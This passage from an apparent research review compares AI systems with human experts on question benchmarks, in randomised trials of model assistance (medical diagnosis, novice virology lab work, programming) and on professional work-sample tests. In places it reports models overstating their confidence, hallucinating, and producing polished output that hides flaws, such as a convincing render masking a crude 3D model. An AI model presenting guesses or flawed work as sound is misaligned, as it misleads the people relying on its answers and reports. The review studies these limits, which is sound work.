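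Developers might also exaggerate their scores, for example by running a model many times and reporting only its most common answer to each question. Epoch AI compared its own Diamond results for the eight models with the published ones and found no significant difference for any of them. Six of the seven developers who had published a score claimed more than Epoch AI measured, but only by 0.4 to 2.8 points. For the eighth model, from Mistral, Epoch AI used a third party's score. Given the margins of error, Epoch AI could have detected only exaggerations of roughly four to six points or more, but that is precise enough here because GPT-5 led the experts by about 15 points. The comparison can't reveal contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will do just as well when Epoch AI runs the test.

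The best evidence against the worry about contamination comes from tests that models cannot have seen. On the AI Security Institute's private biology questions, a model first beat the experts at the beginning of 2024. On GPQA, which has been public since late 2023, models passed the experts roughly a year later, according to Margondai and colleagues. If models had beaten experts mainly by memorising answers, we would expect them to have done so on the public test first. The two tests differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

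At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini earned 35 of 42 points on newly written problems within the human time limit, an officially certified gold-medal result. The human contestants were gifted school students, however, so the result is better evidence of reasoning than of specialist knowledge. Models also don't always beat experts on new questions, since scientists outperformed them on OpenAI's altered laboratory protocols.

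### When wrong answers cost nothing

Most question tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so test-takers lose nothing by guessing. But an adviser who guesses can do a lot of harm, and people value experts partly for admitting when they don't know.

Suppose a model and an expert take a 100-question test. The model gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The expert gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 40. Their scores depend on how many points the examiner deducts for each wrong answer.

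| Points lost per wrong answer | Model | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 |
| ¼ | 50 | 47.5 |
| ⅓ | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | −60 | 20 |

The model leads by ten points if errors carry no penalty, and the expert leads if the penalty is more than a third of a point per error. A penalty of a third is natural for a multiple-choice test with four options, because it makes a blind guess worth nothing on average. The guesser has a one-in-four chance of gaining a point and a three-in-four chance of losing a third of a point, which cancel out. If the penalty is *p* points, a test-taker should answer only when her chance of being right is above *p* / (1 + *p*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

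This objection is limited because deductions can reverse a ranking only if somebody declines to answer. When both sides answer everything, the one with more right answers also has fewer wrong ones and wins under any penalty. In the AI Security Institute's biology set, the best model of 2025 got about 61% right and the experts got 38%. If the model answered every question and each error lost a point, it would score 61 − 39 = 22 points per 100 questions. Experts with 38 right answers would need fewer than 16 wrong ones to beat that. They missed 62, so they would have had to recognise that they couldn't answer at least 47 of those, about three quarters. Some might have managed it, since the institute had noticed people giving up on questions that looked too hard, but no published score shows how many would have.

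How well a model could use an "I don't know" option depends on its calibration. Humanity's Last Exam had models give a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. It grouped answers by confidence, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and combined the gaps into one error figure, with extra weight on large gaps. For models released up to early 2025, the errors ranged from 73% for DeepSeek-R1 to 89% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1 was right 8% of the time and had an error of 83%, so it must typically have claimed to be about 90% sure.

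The filter on the questions exaggerates those figures. A perfectly calibrated model that claims 80% confidence on each of 100 questions would get about 80 right. If an examiner kept only the ones it got wrong, its accuracy on them would be zero and its calibration error would be 80 points. The exam's organisers did something close to this, so the errors describe how the models behaved on questions chosen to defeat them and aren't a general measure of overconfidence.

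Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues in which language models mostly claimed between 80% and 100% confidence whether or not they were right. They also cite an argument by Kalai and Vempala that a statistically calibrated language model must sometimes hallucinate, or state false things as fact, about rare facts. Later work by Kalai and colleagues attributes hallucination partly to developers training and testing models in ways that reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. Some testers have started to measure hallucination directly, including Artificial Analysis, whose AA-Omniscience test also covers factual recall.

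Margondai and colleagues also claim that human experts usually have a sense of the limits of their competence that current models lack. That is plausible, but showing it requires confidence ratings from both experts and models on the same questions. The human participants in *SciPredict* report their confidence with each answer, so this comparison is practical.

### What a sound comparison would report

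Testers first have to decide what counts as fair conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and models the same instructions, answer format and tools. McCaslin and colleagues put more weight on getting the best performance from both. These aims can conflict, because a biologist works best with colleagues and plenty of time, which a model may not need. A tester could run the comparison both ways, once under identical conditions and once with each side working as it normally would, and publish both results. If the baseline is the experts' best attempt, the model should get as many attempts as they did.

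The report should also give results by topic, because an average can hide large gaps. The Decoder describes a test built around real research tasks, on which GPT-5 scored 0.85 out of 1 at retrosynthesis (working backwards from a molecule to the ingredients that could make it) but only 0.23 at deducing a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, a routine laboratory measurement. A chemist might find GPT-5 helpful for the first task but be badly misled by it on the second.

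For each topic, testers should publish the estimated share of faulty questions and say whether the questions had ever been public. They should also give separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" for the model and for the experts. A toxicologist and a quiz player could then each decide how heavily to penalize wrong answers, and they might reasonably disagree about whether the model or the experts know more.

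## Experiments in which people use a model's knowledge

In a question test, nobody has to act on the model's answers. A patient or laboratory worker who consults a model has to describe the problem, judge whether the reply is right and act on it, and a mistake at any of these steps can keep the model's knowledge from helping. Researchers can measure how much it helps in practice by running a randomised trial, which decides by chance who has access to a model. The two groups otherwise differ only by luck, so a difference in results too large to be luck shows the effect of having the model.

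Trials with models from 2023 to 2025 mostly found much smaller benefits than the models' test scores suggest. Some trials were too small to detect a moderate benefit, so their uncertainty ranges matter as much as their estimates.

### Medical advice for the public and for physicians

In an Oxford-led trial of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, Bean and colleagues had 1,298 members of the public work through medical scenarios. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios when tested alone, but people using them identified it in fewer than 34.5%. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), these people did no better than a control group without AI.

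So in at least 60 of every 100 scenarios, a model could name the condition but the person using it did not. The models plainly had the medical knowledge, but they were tested on prepared descriptions, whereas the participants had to convey the problem in conversation. The participants also weren't ill. Real patients know their own symptoms better than a stranger's, but they may be frightened or in pain, so their results could be better or worse.

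Physicians should find a model easier to use, because they know which symptoms matter and can recognise a silly diagnosis. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 US physicians at the end of 2023. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Each had an hour to complete as many as possible of six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

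The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjusting for differences between cases and physicians, Goh and colleagues estimated a benefit of 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. This rules out a large average benefit but not a modest one. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent 82 fewer seconds on each case, but the interval ranges from 195 seconds saved to 31 seconds lost.

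GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, 16 points higher than physicians working without it (interval 2 to 30). This comparison somewhat favours GPT-4. The researchers had refined their prompt in advance, and they ran it only three times on the same six cases. Empty boxes earned no points, so a model that fills in every box has an advantage over a physician who is short of time, even if their diagnoses are equally good. Clinicians had also already examined the patients and summarised the findings, which is a large part of a physician's work. GPT-4 is older than most of the systems this report covers, so the trial is better evidence of how physicians use a model than of what a 2025 model could add.

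### Writing a protocol and carrying it out

The two main results from biology look contradictory. In a study by the AI Security Institute, non-experts wrote a protocol for a virology procedure using either frontier models or only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing.

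The figure of 4.7 is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives about 1.18, which corresponds to a success rate of 54%, a large increase. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the rate with a model would have been 82%, also a large increase.

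Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had novices do the laboratory work as well. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They were given goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. Three of the five tasks made up a core sequence that models the production of a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

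Four people with models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Two more successes among the model users would have put them ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

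The novices with models did get further, however. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of them completed the step than novices without models. In cell culture, 69% of them succeeded against 55% of the others, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses much more of the data.

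AISI's study found that a model made people much better at writing a protocol, while Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found model users and the internet group about equally likely to complete the work. These results are compatible if some of the advantage is lost in the laboratory, but the trial is too small to show how much. If the whole advantage had carried over, the model users' odds of finishing would have been 4.7 times those of the internet group. About 25% of them would then have finished, 3.8 times the internet group's rate, which is outside Hong and colleagues' interval. With an odds ratio of 2.8, the bottom of AISI's range, about 16% would have finished, or 2.5 times the internet group's rate, which is just inside the interval.

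There are good reasons to expect some of this advantage to disappear. A novice who can't keep cells alive will fail even with an excellent protocol. The internet group also had eight weeks to find its own instructions, so a head start in planning would matter less by the end. The people with the patience and dexterity to finish were probably also the most able to manage without a model, in which case many of the people the models helped were going to fail later anyway.

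The two studies also involve different amounts of work. A protocol is a single piece of text, which is what language models are best at producing. Hong and colleagues' participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, interpret their failures and try again. Even this was easier than a real project, because the laboratory was already equipped and participants didn't have to join the separate tasks into one continuous procedure.

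### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, tested experienced programmers. An inability to tell good advice from bad may explain why novices fail, but it doesn't explain these programmers' results. Sixteen developers worked on large software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

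AI increased the time the developers took by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. This is a strong reason not to rely on users' impressions of how much a model helps them, which are by far the most common kind of evidence.

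Becker and colleagues looked for explanations for the slowdown in screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between tasks. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. They spent 9% of their time checking and correcting its output, and another 4% waiting for it. AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best, where they had the least to learn from it. Becker and colleagues say that programmers starting a small new project, or working on unfamiliar code, might well have saved a lot of time.

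A follow-up that began in August 2025 gave a different but unclear result. METR (2026) had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time when AI was allowed (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 newcomers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include no effect.

Many developers had by then become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without it, particularly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. AI probably saves the most time for the people and tasks missing from the study, so METR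 thinks the true saving was likely larger than it measured. It thinks AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speed-up.

### Where the benefit gets lost

A person using a model can fail because she asked badly, misjudged which advice to follow, or lacked the physical skill to follow it, or because the model was wrong. These causes call for different remedies, but most of the trials don't show which one was responsible. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that Goh and colleagues did not measure why the physicians with GPT-4 did so much worse than GPT-4 alone.

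Uncritical acceptance of the AI's output can't have been the main failing of the physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial. A physician who had given GPT-4 the researchers' prompt and copied out its reply would have scored about 92%. The physicians scored 76%, so they must have asked for less, got worse answers to their own prompts, or disregarded good ones. Margondai and colleagues report that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would have done alone, and they regard uncritical acceptance as the main failing. Their largest source is a synthesis of experiments that mostly predate frontier language models.

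Inexperience with prompting may explain why some people gain little from a model. Of the 50 physicians, 29 used language models less than once a month or had never used one regularly. GPT-4 raised scores by 5 points among the more frequent users and made practically no difference among the rest, but the intervals are wide (−7 to 16 for the frequent users), so this is weak evidence. The laboratory evidence is mixed. In its own unpublished studies, the AI Security Institute found that novices who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success in cell culture, even after everyone had received four hours of training in using models. Neither finding shows whether heavier use helps, because keen people may both ask more questions and work harder, while people who are struggling may also ask more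 questions.

A chatbot can be partly at fault when a user gives it an incomplete story, because a doctor would ask for the rest. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* argues that testers should check whether a chatbot does the same before it gives advice. It also cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. In more than half of the emergencies, the system recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice was also far more likely to change if a friend or relative in the description played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most of the changes made the advice less urgent. The effect of the users' words can't be separated from the model's error here, since a good doctor would have discounted the friend's or relative's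 opinion.

People who trust a model too much become much less accurate when its advice is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than systems in clinical use have, so the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists are misled in practice. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI still reasoned less accurately when the researchers planted errors in a model's advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training helped.

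Sánchez suggests that people benefit most when they can check the output with little effort. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, AI that reads images raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand. A radiologist can look at the region the AI has marked, but she has to redo much of the reasoning to check a diagnosis written in fluent prose. This hypothesis also fits the programmers. They were able to check the AI's code, but checking took up part of the time the AI might have saved them.

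At least part of the shortfall in the laboratory result came from gaps in the models' knowledge, although these systems had beaten specialists on written biology tests. The models' help failed most clearly in DNA assembly, which begins with choosing the right sequences and reagents. Model users ordered materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often got these choices wrong. The final stage of this task was also the only one of the 22 steps at which the internet group did better. Lack of hand skill may have contributed, since both groups named YouTube, where videos can show technique, as their most helpful source, ahead of any single model. But it doesn't fit the pattern across tasks very well, because the models helped most with growing cells, which depends heavily on technique. Hong and colleagues note that newer models with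 specialised biological training make fewer errors in choosing sequences and reagents.

Better trials could isolate each cause. Researchers could give participants the model's best answer, so that they wouldn't need to prompt it well, and see how many use it. They could also give the novices' model-written protocols to skilled technicians. If the technicians succeeded, the problem would be the novices' laboratory skills, and if they failed, it would be the protocols. AISI has done something similar by testing selected model-written protocols in a laboratory, but this doesn't show whether novices could follow them.

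### Why usefulness is not autonomy

All these trials measure what a model adds to a person's work. People decided what to attempt, noticed when something had gone wrong and judged when the work was finished. An autonomous system would have to do all of that itself, but a model that couldn't might still be extremely useful, as a textbook is. A model that could do the whole job alone might add nothing for someone who already does it well or who ignores the model's help, so the small benefits in these trials don't show that the models couldn't work alone.

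GPT-4's 92% does not measure autonomy, because clinicians had already collected the facts and set the questions. The developers' 19% loss of time does not measure how well agents work alone either. Becker and colleagues mention preliminary tests that come closer, in which agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked without a person on some of the same software projects. The agents often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests that the projects require.

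Greater autonomy has also begun to make usefulness harder to measure. By late 2025, some programmers in METR's follow-up worked on another task while an agent ran, and some ran several agents at once, so they had trouble saying how long each task had taken them. METR is considering trials that assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but recruiting for these would be even harder, since half of the volunteers would have to give up AI altogether.

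## Professional work judged against human work

Unlike the trials with human users, work-sample tests give an AI system a piece of professional work to do without human help. Testers then compare the result with a professional's work or with a checklist that a professional wrote. The best systems released in 2025 beat or equalled professionals in about three quarters of the comparisons on one such test, but on only about one project in 25 on another.

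### What the system receives and who judges it

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, covers 44 mainly computer-based occupations with large total wage bills, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, any files needed and a finished product, and takes a professional about seven hours on average.

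In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) describe a task for an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer. The system receives a spreadsheet of prices and a potential client's request for a quote. It has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online and return the quote as an Excel file.

A second professional from the same occupation then sees the request and ranks two unlabelled products, one from the system and one from a human. This takes over an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess which was which, because Grok occasionally named itself and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

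*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives the system a messier starting point. Teams of investment bankers, management consultants and lawyers acted out client projects for five to ten days, with one person playing the client. The emails, spreadsheets, reports and slides from each project became a "world" of 166 files on average. Professionals then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can finish using the files in one of the 33 worlds, with web search switched off. One task is to work out a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using a share price from a valuation model and earnings from the annual accounts. Of the 480 tasks, 422 require only a written reply.

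The professionals estimated that a task takes 1.8 hours on average. Other experts who tried 96 of the tasks took 1.4 hours on average, instead of the predicted 1.7. To pass, an agent must meet every item on a checklist of about four. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, checks whether each item is met.

For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues bought past projects from freelancers for an average of $41 each, including the brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The 240 projects had taken people an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of 11.5 hours. In one project, the AI system receives photographs of earbuds and has to make a 3D model of them and five animations of their features.

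Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote. The AI's version passes if it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The evaluators have up to 20 minutes for each project and can stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the product unusable.

### How the systems of 2025 did

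GPT-4o, a 2024 model, won or tied 13.7% of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6% when OpenAI published the test in autumn 2025. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro, released at the end of that year, reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

A score of 50% would not quite mean equality with the professionals. Two equally good workers would each win half of the comparisons that don't end in a tie, so each would have a score of

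50% + half the share of ties.

For GPT-5.2 Pro, that threshold is 57%, and it scored 17 points higher. Claude Opus 4.1 lost more than half of its comparisons, so it was behind the professionals. By the end of 2025, then, an AI system could match or beat professionals at some kinds of paid work, at least when the tasks were as neatly specified as these.

The same generation of models did much worse on APEX-Agents. Gemini 3 Flash passed 24.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 passed 23.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 30%.

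Vidgen and colleagues ran every agent eight times on each task, which shows how consistent the agents were. Gemini 3 Flash passed 36.7% of the tasks at least once and 13.4% all eight times, so it never completed about 63% and completed 23% only sometimes. If it had had the same 24% chance on every task, it would have passed about 89% of them at least once and almost none all eight times. An employer could leave an agent alone with the tasks it always completes, but would first have to identify them.

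On the Remote Labor Index, scores in October 2025 ranged from 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.5% for Manus, a commercial agent. Manus's score represents six of 240 projects. Those six were cheap projects, for which clients had paid $1,720, about 1.2% of the $143,991 total.

The successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, written reports and interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues describe failures such as a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the products, missing or malformed parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. A product could have more than one of these faults. Scale AI, which helped make the test, concluded that agents were good at creating something from a simple prompt but bad at editing and at following a precise brief. One agent,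 asked to change the cut of the diamond in a picture of a ring, ignored the picture and submitted two new rings that didn't match each other.

A freelancer would have noticed many of these faults by opening the file. Mazeika and colleagues also attribute many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially when checking requires looking or listening. This supports METR's explanation that systems often had the knowledge for each step but could not complete a whole project.

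However, some of this weakness was easy to fix. GPT-5 originally put black squares in over half of the PDFs it made for GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues then prompted it to convert its files to images and check the layout. The share of agents that inspected their work rose from 15% to 97%, the black squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. But 64% of its PowerPoint files still had egregious formatting errors, down from 86%, so GPT-5 often failed to notice or fix errors even when prompted to check its work.

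### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, covers more occupations than the other three and makes little use of human judges. More than 250 professionals submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. The benchmark turns these into 1,490 task instances in 55 fields, though some instances share a workflow and differ only in their data. Only 150 instances are public, so developers can't train their models on the rest.

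A computer program scores most of the work against the professional's own version. Many tasks have a condition that the work must meet before its quality counts. For instance, when an agent writes instructions for a machine tool, the program first checks whether the tool would collide with anything. If it would, the score is zero; otherwise, the program measures how accurately the tool would cut the part. For the few tasks that need visual judgement, an AI model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the output.

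Sun and colleagues tested systems from 2026, after the period the claim covers. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, earned full credit on 24.0% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, did so on 22.0%. Codex passed 38.1% of the easiest group and 22.7% of a group chosen to cover every field. It passed none of the hardest 38 tasks, and no system passed more than one of them.

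Unlike GDPval's scores, these scores don't measure how far an agent is behind people, because a second professional given the same instructions might also fail some of the program's checks.

Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach. They conclude that lack of knowledge of the field was the main obstacle, more than poor execution. This is some evidence against the view that the systems had all the knowledge they needed. Agents often wrote their own scripts where a professional would have used the industry's software.

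That is mostly a lack of know-how, which written questions measure poorly, so it doesn't contradict the models' high scores on such questions. The classification may also count some problems with execution as ignorance. A graphical program is the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, yet agents seldom used one. An agent may know which program an architect would use but avoid it because it operates the program poorly. Sun told The College Fix, in *‘Far from human level’*, that the models "still lack practical experience when it comes to execution-heavy workflows".

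### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Time a person needs | Who decides | Best score at publication | Best later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours on average | Professionals choosing between two products | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| APEX-Agents | About 2 hours on average | An AI model with a checklist | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours on average | Three human evaluators | 2.5% (Manus) | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
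| Agents' Last Exam | Hours to weeks | Mostly computer programs | 24.0% (GPT-5.5) | – |

Task length doesn't explain the pattern. Systems do much better on GDPval than on APEX-Agents, even though APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, they do no worse on projects that took people longer.

Scores depend heavily on the type of product. Most Remote Labor Index projects produce visual or audio work, such as an animation or a 3D model, and AI systems are generally weaker at these than at text. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and usually produce office files. Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing, because AI systems could already do many such projects and including them would have provided little information. That is reasonable for a test meant to track progress, but it makes the automation rate lower than it would be for freelance work as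 a whole. Vidgen and colleagues let contributors try out frontier agents while writing tasks and adjust the tasks in response, which probably lowered the scores on APEX-Agents too.

Multimedia work also requires operating complicated software. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, some agents worked on a Linux desktop, which could not run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use less capable alternatives. Others had no desktop and made videos through a separate Google model, Veo 3. Brand and Burnham point out that those agents were limited by Veo's weaknesses, including its trouble drawing legible text. An agent's low score on such a project can reflect its tools as much as its ability to plan and carry out the work.

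GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only what the system needs, while APEX-Agents mixes the relevant documents with duplicates, half-finished work and files about other clients. An agent that could do the calculation may still take a figure from the wrong spreadsheet. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context on GDPval, the models did worse, so some of the high GDPval scores depend on someone having already gathered the facts.

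None of these tests lets the system ask questions, as people ordinarily can at work. This limit probably matters most on design projects, where a client's taste is hard to put into a brief. The freelancers whose work set the standard may have been able to ask the client about it.

The rules for passing differ too. A product can win a GDPval comparison by being slightly better than a mediocre human one. On the Remote Labor Index, a client must also be willing to accept it. APEX-Agents gives no credit for partly completed tasks. Gemini 3 Flash met, on average, 39.5% of a task's checklist items but completed only 24.0% of the tasks.

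Appearance may also have influenced the GDPval graders. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text but 45% to 48% on Excel, PDF and PowerPoint files. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude was strongest on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. The plain-text and file tasks come from different occupations, so the gap doesn't prove that graders favoured attractive documents. But a client who depends on the figures should care more about GPT-5's accuracy than Claude's formatting.

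### What changed between rounds of the Remote Labor Index

The best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months, but the later systems also worked under much better conditions. In 2025, agents that used a desktop had a default limit of one hour, and an AI deliverable cost an average of $2.34 to produce, compared with the average of $633 that clients had paid freelancers. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that each project may now take up to 24 hours, on a computer with over 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor if the task needs one. The budget is $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text.

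The testers also added a second agent that acts as a demanding client. It opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, and the first agent revises until the second accepts the work or the budget runs out. This supplies some of the checking that the 2025 agents didn't do. The system is no less autonomous, because no person takes part, but the later score is for a model with a better scaffold.

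More time and software can't account for most of the rise. According to Brand and Burnham, the testers had already extended the time limit and installed more programs before they tried Claude Opus 4.5, which scored only 4%. The scaffold can't explain why Fable 5 scored 15.8% and Opus 4.8 only 8.3%, since both ran in Claude Code with the critic. Fable 5's larger budget may have helped, though it was meant to offset the model's higher price.

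The critic's effect is harder to judge, because the Center for AI Safety says that it improves results but doesn't give a figure, and all three models in the new round were from 2026. Running Manus or GPT-5 again with the critic and the larger budget would show how far the original 2.5% understated what 2025 models could do. Until then, the sixfold increase is best treated as the combined progress of models and scaffolds.

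Scaffolds also affect scores on the other tests. On Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of tasks when run in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor. Sun and colleagues estimate that among well-built systems, the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of scaffold. Brand and Burnham suspect that the tools in APEX-Agents lowered models' scores, because many of them just repackage common programming tools that the models can already use.

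### Human and automated judges

Human judgement of finished work is expensive, and its reliability varies. GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the work fails. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of the products at random would agree about 94% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues' later checks provide better evidence for the low scores. They reviewed every product that the evaluators had passed. Two of them also judged a random sample of 50 comparisons and found no good work that the evaluators had wrongly rejected. A sample of that size gives 95% confidence that no more than 5.8% of rejections were mistaken. At that upper limit, Manus's rate would rise from 2.5% to about 8%, still far below the freelancers' level.

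The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the evaluators with an AI agent that opens both products in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The center adjusted this judge's threshold until its overall pass rate for four earlier systems was about 3%, close to the human evaluators' 3.3%. The judge then rated two newer models it had not seen before. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's products, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, it passed 18.8%, compared with 8.33% for human evaluators.

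On 240 projects, GPT-5.5's two rates correspond to about 43 passes from the judge and 15 from humans. Humans rejected at least 28 of the 43 products the judge accepted, so the judge was wrong about most of the work it approved. Its overall pass rate had matched the human rate for earlier systems, but it may not have passed the same projects, and newer models may produce work whose flaws are harder to see. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and examine it, which today's agents do badly.

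The judge ranked the systems in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). It could therefore help a developer see which of two models is better, but it can't establish how much work either can do.

Automated marking works much better when the question is narrow, such as whether a reply contains the right ratio. Vidgen and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash's marks matched experts' on 98.5% of 747 checklist decisions. GDPval's automated grader, which chooses between two whole products, agreed with human experts 66% of the time. That is only five percentage points below the experts' agreement with each other, but OpenAI doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for them.

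### What a high score would mean for whole jobs

Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI can take over whole jobs. The tasks are self-contained, and someone has already decided what needs doing, written it down and separated it from the rest of the business. They expect people in these professions to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as has happened to programmers.

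A survey by Vidgen and colleagues suggests that the tests leave out about half of the job. The 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers surveyed reported spending 47% of their time on core work such as research, financial modelling and drafting. Meetings took 14%, other communication 14% and administration 11%, and most of the rest went on learning. A system could get full marks on APEX-Agents without showing that it can do any of this other work. Some of it might disappear if a machine did the core tasks, since colleagues would have less to coordinate, but much of it is finding out what a client wants.

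The conclusion is less convincing for freelancers, because a single project can be all a client buys. If agents passed nearly all of the Remote Labor Index, many clients could replace the freelancer, provided they could write a complete brief and recognise good work. Mazeika and colleagues go further and argue that a system able to do all current remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they appear. But they left projects that require teamwork or conversation with a client out of the index, and they accept that a system with a perfect score might still do worse than people on those.

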